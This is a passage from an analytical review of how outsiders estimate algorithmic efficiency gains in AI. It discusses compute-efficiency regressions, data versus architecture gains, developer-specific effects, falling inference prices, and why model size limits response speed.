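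Leaving closed models out causes a different error. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's tier, and it may have used less compute than Grok 3. Scher excluded it for lack of a good compute estimate. If o1 did use less, including it would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply.

Post-training is a larger gap, because most of the compute figures cover only pre-training. If a developer spends 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the data show half the model's true compute, and the model looks twice as efficient as it is. Scher judged that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of the models in the study. The ratio is probably much higher for recent reasoning models. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that reinforcement learning for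 OpenAI's o3 took about as much compute as pre-training GPT-4.

Estimates based on loss have the opposite problem, because post-training can make a model much better at useful tasks without lowering its loss. Redwood Research therefore guessed that the true gain was about 4.5× a year, compared with a loss-based figure of 3×. Researchers don't know the size of either error, so they can't subtract one from the other.

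In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill criticizes the equation itself. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let efficiency depend only on the date, which assumes that every lab had equally good methods and data in any given year. In fact, Mertens and colleagues found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Whitfill argues that such differences would do little harm to the estimate if they were unrelated to how much compute and data each lab used. But labs choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

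The resulting bias could go either way. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of the methods, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If labs with excellent methods instead use less data, because they can beat their rivals without paying for a larger dataset, data looks less useful than it is and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true gain of 45% a year. The equation gave 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

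Whitfill suspects that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate is too high. They calculated the rate of progress by dividing the effect of a year's passing by β, the exponent for the effect of more data. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but they got about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that they overstated the rate about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, compute needs would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two sets of studies differ in many other ways. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data. Even so, Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the 2026 review.

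The criticism is a particular problem for studying undisclosed efficiency gains, because the equation leaves out each lab's private advantage in a given year, which is what outsiders most want to know. Whitfill proposes experiments in which the researcher chooses each model's method and amount of compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

The higher estimates also imply total gains that seem too large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho notes that the two designs do not look different enough for that. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had a similar problem with a smaller total. Their estimated rate implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

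In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment, taking the period as 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They tested normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), the encoding of word positions, the rule for updating the parameters and a few other components, all on small Transformers. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

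The researchers then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested: about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Combined with the improvements they had tested, these came to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found most of the rest by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−p) for LSTMs and as C^(−q) for Transformers, with q larger than p, then the Transformer's efficiency gain grows with its training compute C:

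gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

With illustrative values of p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.8, even if no new algorithms are invented. A modern Transformer's advantage over an early one did not grow with compute in this way, so the refinements made since 2017 seem to give about the same gain at any scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers multiplies training efficiency by 352. Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and tokens, which also matters more in larger runs, multiplies it by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the gain they were trying to explain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the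 combined gain.

The exact total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. An earlier version of the study gave 6,930×, twice the revised figure. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large Transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that the gap grows with compute is more reliable. The gain from mixture of experts may also grow with compute, although Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put this gain at 7× and 20× in larger runs, and still rising with compute.

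If efficiency gains grow with scale, no single figure describes the whole field's gain over a given period. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods raised efficiency only about 20× at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have delivered from hardware. Using earlier figures from that study, Forethought puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400× for a developer whose compute grew with the leading labs', but at 155× for one that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. These estimates imply that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the first developer and every 13 months for the second.

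The choice of reference method matters just as much. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, over which their gain is assumed to be a constant factor of two.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. A lab that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would still appear to find better algorithms every year. Byrnes guesses that changes to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, have improved efficiency less than tenfold in total.

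*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a constant yearly multiplier is the wrong model, but suggests that labs may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Labs short of compute might have looked for methods that help small runs, as academic researchers do to some extent today. If so, progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP was slow partly because few people were trying to improve training at that scale.

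Governments that regulate AI by training compute need to know how fast training efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, in two years it would take about 10^24 FLOP at the lower rate and 3 × 10^21 at the higher one, an about 400-fold difference. Forethought argues that if most gains require large training runs, a cap on the size of runs would remain more effective than these estimates suggest. That argument is stronger for new methods than for distillation, which helps small developers most.

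### How much of the gain comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, and loss is a poor way to compare them, since a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict. Better data could therefore matter much more for benchmark scores than it does in their analysis. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, released two years earlier, but performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resembled the benchmarks.

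Millidge relied on experience in the field and proposed settling the matter by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a similar experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

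Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap when measured in compute. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations showed a similar overlap, so combining estimates of individual improvements can overstate the total.

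The result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from careful filtering, while a large one can learn from good text even when much poor text is mixed in. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a lab training on tens of trillions of tokens would have to repeat it many times. Patel and Han add that much research on model design makes large runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small runs cannot measure. On the other hand, they tested only public datasets, mostly drawn from the same archive of web pages. They did not test synthetic data or examples written by paid experts, on which the leading labs spend heavily.

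Nanochat, a small open project, also provides evidence that data plays a large role. It can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 8× from better data, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware. The division is a guess, but it shows how a large saving can arise without any large algorithmic discovery. Ho thinks data and scale-dependent methods are both important, but that data better explains why models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute.

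Benchmark scores may overstate how broadly some of the gain from data applies. If developers collect examples that resemble the benchmarks, the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for a given level of general ability. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism, since models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

Data also spreads less easily than algorithms. Redwood Research notes that purchased data accumulates with spending, as compute does, and can't be reduced to a few ideas or a small amount of code. An engineer who changes employers can explain a new training method to colleagues but can't memorize a collection of expert-written examples. An advantage in data could therefore outlast the few months' lead that labs expect from a secret method, although a rival with enough money can pay the same kinds of experts to write new examples.

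## Statistical estimates of what each developer keeps to itself

Mertens and colleagues gave each major developer its own term in their equation, because an equation in which efficiency depends only on the date cannot measure one company's advantage. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering.

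### The regression

The equation relates a model's score to its training compute, its release period and its developer:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. C is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The period term takes one value for each of three spans of nine months to a year, measured against the first. The developer term, or developer effect, takes one value for each of ten major developers, measured against a group of small ones. The residual is the part of a model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

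The researchers estimated b at 0.789. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.789, or about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The same coefficient converts any other effect into an equivalent amount of compute, the compute factor M:

M = 10^(effect / b)

For the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, the effect is 0.692, so M = 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A model from that period needed about 7.5 times less compute than one from the first period to reach the same score, assuming the developer was equally good in both periods.

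The effect for the middle period, which began in October 2023, is 0.702, so by this measure all of the shared progress came between the first period and the second. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different method. It uses the same leaderboard to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. On MMLU-Pro this score hardly changed between mid-2024 and March 2025, but on hard mathematics problems it kept rising.

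The developer effects convert the same way. The 95% ranges below are calculated from the published standard errors, with b held at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61× | 41× to 92× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60× | 37× to 99× |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13× | 0.2× to 950× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
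| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9× | 0.2× to 380× |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5× | 1× to 23× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2× | 0.6× to 8× |

Nvidia and Microsoft, which mostly released small models, have the largest effects. The data are compatible with OpenAI being anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to 550 times as efficient. This range is probably so wide because OpenAI's models are large. When the researchers split the major developers' 122 models at the median compute, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had none in the lower half. The regression therefore compares these labs with small developers across several orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in b becomes a large error in the developer effect. Letting b vary would widen the ranges further. If b is lower than 0.789, the regression attributes more of OpenAI's performance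 to its developer effect, and each unit of that effect also corresponds to more compute.

The ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft are too narrow. The researchers clustered their standard errors by developer, which is sensible for the other coefficients but ignores the scatter among a developer's own models when estimating the error in that developer's effect.

Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, even after allowing for compute, period and developer. If this scatter is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4. So even if outsiders knew the exact training compute of five models from one lab, they could estimate the lab's average efficiency only to within a factor of 3.6 either way. At that precision, they could barely detect a fourfold secret advantage, which would be very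 valuable to a lab.

### What a developer effect contains

The regression does not distinguish secret methods from published ones, although Mertens and colleagues call the developer effect "secret sauce". If DeepSeek describes a method in full in a technical report, the method raises DeepSeek's developer effect as much as a secret one would, until other developers adopt it. The effect is also an average over two and a half years. If a lab found an important method in late 2024, most of the gain would appear in the residuals of its later models.

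The developer effect also includes data and teacher models. The study's best example of falling compute requirements shows how much a teacher can matter. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the study period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction that the researchers attribute about equally to shared progress and developer effects. Nvidia made Minitron from a finished model with 15.6 billion parameters instead of training it from scratch. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) explains that they removed the parts that contributed least and retrained the rest to imitate the original.

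The retraining used 94 billion tokens on a model of 4.2 billion parameters, so 6 × N × D gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, matching the study's figure. The original model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 300 times as much as the retraining and six times as much as Flan-UL2. Counting the original model's training therefore eliminates the 50-fold saving. Muralidharan and colleagues put Nvidia's saving at a factor of 1.8 for the whole family of three models, compared with training each one from scratch, which is useful but far less than 61×.

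Some of the effect may come from preparing models for the kind of question in the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 open-weight models from before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones very little, which closed the gap.

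Differences between developers shrank in the same way. Before the fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better for their compute than Meta's Llama 2 or Pythia, a family of research models whose training data contained few such questions. Afterwards, all three scored nearly the same for a given amount of compute. Memorised test answers probably don't explain the earlier gap, because the newer models also lost their lead on MMLU when the researchers stopped listing the four options and checked which answer each model gave the highest probability. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

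Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew their dividing line one month after the start of Mertens and colleagues' middle period, the period in which all of the measured shared progress appears. Part of the 7.5-fold gain may therefore come from practice at multiple-choice questions. The experiment covered no closed models and none above 70 billion parameters, so it cannot show how much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's effect comes from such practice. The gain is still real if users ask similar questions, because a lab that collects good practice material then gets a more useful model for its compute. But a rival can cancel this advantage with a modest amount of fine-tuning, which would not cancel the advantage of a better network design.

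Errors in the compute figures also distort the developer effects. The study lists DeepSeek's V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The listed figure matches a calculation using all the parameters, but only the active ones determine training compute, and using those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times less. Overstating a model's compute makes its developer look less efficient, so DeepSeek's developer effect, the lowest of the ten, may reflect this error more than its methods.

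### Whether scale decides the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute drives progress at the frontier and that hidden methods matter mainly for making small models cheaper. They argue that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to chips, and that progress at the frontier may slow considerably if the growth of compute slows. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, says in its announcement, *3 Questions* (2026), that scale alone explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

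The exact shares are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The researchers added up the terms of the equation for each model and divided the compute term by the total. The resulting percentages are less informative than they look, because the compute term is a logarithm and has no natural starting point. Counting compute from about 10^18 FLOP reproduces 77% and 88% with the published coefficients. Counting from 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81%, with the same models and the same regression.

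The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, which is more than the whole improvement, +0.7 to shared progress and +0.3 to OpenAI's higher developer effect. The remaining −1.3 is the difference between the two models' residuals, which means GPT-4.5 did much worse than its compute would predict.

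The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never disclosed. For GPT-4.5 and 15 other models, the study relies on estimates by Alan D. Thompson (2026), a consultant who keeps a large online table of models (and not the study's co-author Neil Thompson). He bases his estimates on prices, chip supplies, rumours, private contacts and the pattern in open models, and advises readers to treat a figure of 2 trillion parameters as anything from 1 to 4 trillion. He estimates training tokens by starting from a customary ratio of tokens to parameters, so an error in the parameter count also affects the token count and is compounded in the compute estimate. He also considers how much a model's benchmark scores have risen, including its MMLU-Pro score. Where MMLU-Pro scores influenced a compute estimate, the regression is partly predicting those scores from themselves, which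 makes compute look like a better predictor than it is.

The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, which is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other evidence that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak, in the number format usually used for training. Even 100,000 H100s running at peak for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At a realistic 30 to 50% of peak, Epoch's ranges imply roughly 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

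If GPT-4.5's training compute was 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure near the middle of the estimates, compute grew about 330-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compared with nearly 5,000-fold in the study. With the same b, that growth accounts for +2.0 of the 2.5. Scale is still the largest contributor, but it no longer explains the whole difference, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

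Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point. Meta released it in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates from reports of the hardware that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The compute used to train the best available model grew only about 12-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The study's comparison combines growth at the frontier with the gap in 2023 between the frontier and Llama 2, an open-weight model.

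The researchers anticipated doubts about the guessed models and repeated the analysis without them. The best remaining model was DeepSeek's V3, with 73.2%, and compute was again the largest contributor, at +1.5. (The published total of +2.5 for this comparison seems to be a slip, since the two scores imply a rise of about 1.8.) They found this reassuring, but the check relies on the inflated compute figure for V3. With the active parameter count, V3 took only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which accounts for +0.5, or roughly a quarter of the rise. That share is only a rough estimate, because a full correction would also mean recounting every other mixture-of-experts model in the data and estimating b again. Still, the check supports the researchers' conclusion less well than the original analysis does.

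The value of b is in doubt for large models. It is 0.467 in the larger half of the major developers' models and 1.096 in the smaller half, although the researchers found no significant difference when they tested whether b had changed over time. With the lower value, shared progress over the period comes to 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the ranking of developers changes. Microsoft appears about six times as efficient as OpenAI in the full sample, but OpenAI appears about three times as efficient as Microsoft among the large models.

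Combining the lower slope with the lower compute figure for GPT-4.5 reverses the study's main finding. Compute then contributes +1.2 to the rise from Llama 2 70B, while shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta together contribute +1.5. However, the slope among large models may be low partly because compute for the largest ones is overstated, and correcting those figures would make it steeper. Each conclusion follows from a reasonable set of assumptions, and the data do not rule out either set.

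The choice of benchmark also favours scale, because MMLU-Pro tests a great deal of factual knowledge and a small model can store only a limited amount of it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters now reach about 94% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but developer effects mattered somewhat more than with MMLU-Pro. The shared gain rose to 11-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. The study has no data on coding and other long tasks, which are now the main areas of competition between labs.

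Excluding reasoning models pushes the result in the same direction. When the researchers added back the ten they had excluded, including o1, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest part. GPT-5, released five months after the sample ends, is a clearer case. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. For a few months, at least, better methods mattered more than a larger training run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to apply the new methods at that scale, so this does not refute the view that compute decides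 who leads in the long run.

Another reason this kind of regression tends to attribute gains from better methods to compute is that labs choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work, as Whitfill pointed out about the field-wide estimates. If OpenAI's secret methods led it to build larger models, or if those methods help only in very large runs, then its most efficient models are also its largest, and the regression can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of compute.

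If a closed lab disclosed the compute behind several models of different sizes, all trained in the same way, researchers could measure how performance rises with compute within that lab and compare its models with other developers' models at the same compute. Meta has published such compute figures for its Llama families. OpenAI last did so for GPT-3.

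## What prices and response speed reveal

Anyone can look up a closed lab's prices and time its models' responses. Both depend on how much computation each token requires, which depends largely on the model's size. Outsiders therefore use price and speed to estimate the size of closed models and sometimes how quickly the whole field is becoming more efficient.

### What goes into a price

Companies that sell access to a model through an API charge by the token. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which the customer sends. The output price is roughly

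price per token = markup × (cost of the chips per hour ÷ tokens generated per hour)

If eight chips cost $24 an hour and generate 12 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost the company $2. If it sells them for $10, it charges five times its cost.

An AI company could halve its API price for several unrelated reasons. A rival's cheaper model may force it to cut its markup. New chips may generate twice as many tokens per dollar, or new serving software may get twice as many out of the old chips. The company may also replace the model with a smaller one that scores as well. Only the smaller model could be evidence of better training methods, and the company might have matched the old scores by training it on more text.

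A model's price is also hard to pin down. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that one model had three prices at release: the developer's discounted launch price, the standard price on a comparison website, and the prices that resellers charged. Customers can pay less by accepting slower answers or committing to a certain amount of use, and large companies negotiate discounts that rarely become public. Outsiders mostly work from list prices, which may be well above what the biggest customers pay.

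### How fast prices have fallen

Price per token is a poor way to compare models from different years, because reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price per token that any provider charged at the time. The prices come from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models, and run from April 2024 to November 2025.

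For each benchmark they fitted the equation

ln(cost) = a + b × (log-odds of the score) + c × t

where t is the date in years. The cost of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year. The main analysis keeps only models on the price-performance frontier, which means that no earlier model was both cheaper to run and better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and the interval includes no fall at all.

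The researchers then tried to isolate technical progress, first by looking only at open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. This restriction lowered the yearly price fall to 4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, so the researchers multiplied these figures by 0.7, which left about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. They attribute the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to algorithmic progress.

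That figure depends heavily on excluding models off the frontier. A model joins the frontier by being cheaper or better than the models before it, so the selection favours a steep trend. With every open-weight model included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers of the other models may have been aiming for other qualities, such as quick responses. This defence is reasonable if the question is what a careful buyer pays, but it means that the threefold rate describes the best models for their price, not the typical model.

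The adjustment for hardware may also be too small. It uses the price of arithmetic, but running a model also depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests. For example, a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If chips improved similarly during 2024 and 2025, part of the threefold remainder comes from hardware.

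The remainder after removing hardware also includes better serving software, better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. It happens to match the lowest rate Ho gives for training efficiency, but it measures the cost of answering questions rather than training.

Gundlach and colleagues compare the price trends for closed and open models to estimate how much competition has reduced markups. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* explains that separating competition from technical progress matters for forecasts because competition can lower a price only until the excess margin is gone, while technical improvement could continue for longer. In the published frontier figures, all models together became cheaper about 1.2 times as fast as open ones on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times as fast on the mathematics test, but the intervals overlap so much that the effect of competition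 remains uncertain.

The study also found that in November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle-priced part of the GPQA Diamond frontier, while closed models had the best scores. So if closed labs had secret methods that cut the cost of running their cheaper models, they were keeping much of the saving as profit.

Epoch AI's own estimate is higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that prices fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For each date, they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Prices fell fastest in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest in games, at 7- to 10-fold.

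Unlike Gundlach and colleagues' measure, theirs follows the cheapest option at each score and goes back to 2023, before the other study's data begin. It also includes the effects of competition and hardware, so it should be compared with Gundlach and colleagues' 5- to 12-fold figure, not their threefold one. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis.

The most striking example is the fall in the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. According to Roodman and Bye, that score cost 30 cents a question with a model OpenAI released on January 31, 2025. They call the model o3, but it was probably the smaller o3-mini, because o3's version name carries an April date. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The price therefore fell more than 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

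Roodman and Bye also found that the fall in prices slows with time. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of reaching that score is falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of ability until rivals catch up. If so, estimates of a model's size based on its launch price will tend to be too high. Prices can also be too low to cover costs. In a comment on the article, Nils H. Lehr points out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy.

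Zhu reports a much slower decline, with the price at a given capability falling about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. The estimate comes from combining benchmark scores into one capability scale and fitting an equation that relates the logarithm of each model's list price per token to its capability and the month. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scale give annual declines between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold. Dropping six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the rate of decline under two of the three ways of handling errors.

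Part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold arises because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, including many that a buyer looking for the lowest price would ignore. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the lowest price per token among the more capable models fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the capability threshold. Zhu also measures the price of tokens, whereas Roodman and Bye measure the price of answers. If a new model reaches an old score with a tenth of the tokens at the same price per token, an answer costs a tenth as much.

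| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score | Since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a given score, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 12× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, open-weight models, hardware gains removed | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3× |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |
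| Zhu | List price per token of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× |

The choice of statistical method can matter even more than the choice of measure. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits a line to the same coding benchmark data in three standard ways, treating the scatter as error in one variable, the other or both. The resulting halving times are 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, which correspond to yearly cost falls of about 31-fold, 360-fold and 3,200-fold.

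### The o3 price cut

Once a model is on sale, its price rarely changes. Zhu found that list prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one change in a proprietary model's token price in their data. A company that improves its serving software can therefore serve an old model more cheaply for months without outsiders noticing.

On June 10, 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. In a developer forum announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), OpenAI said it had optimized the software that served o3 and called the result the "Same exact model—just cheaper." Willison (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who also credited engineers working on inference.

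Estimating model size from price would have produced a large error that week. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. Judged by price, o3 would have looked four times as large as GPT-4o the day before OpenAI cut o3's price, and slightly smaller the day after.

The software probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the cost, according to Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80% in direct challenge to Gemini*, and few developers had adopted o3 at the old price. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how much of the cut came from lower costs and how much from a lower markup, and the price alone can't show this. If the new software doubled the number of tokens from each chip, the cost per token fell by half and the markup must have fallen by a factor of 2.5. If the markup stayed the same, the same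 chips were generating five times as many tokens.

The claim that the model was unchanged comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in reassuring customers. The version name did stay the same. After the new prices took effect, one customer complained on the forum about paying the old rate for o3-2025-04-16. Outsiders can also check such a claim by repeating earlier benchmarks. A clear drop in scores would show that something had changed. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that nothing had, since a company can sometimes store a model's parameters in fewer bits with little effect on its answers.

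The same announcement introduced o3-pro at $20 for input and $80 for output, ten times the new price of o3. OpenAI said that o3-pro used more compute, so the higher price could reflect the model working longer on each question rather than having more parameters.

### Why speed depends on size

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips must read all the active parameters from memory and use each one in about two operations. For a single user, the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, a chip that many companies use to run models, can read 4.8 trillion bytes and perform about 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 200 operations per byte. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes, so generating a token requires only about one operation per byte, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more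 than 99% of the time.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read, therefore sets a limit on speed:

maximum speed ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

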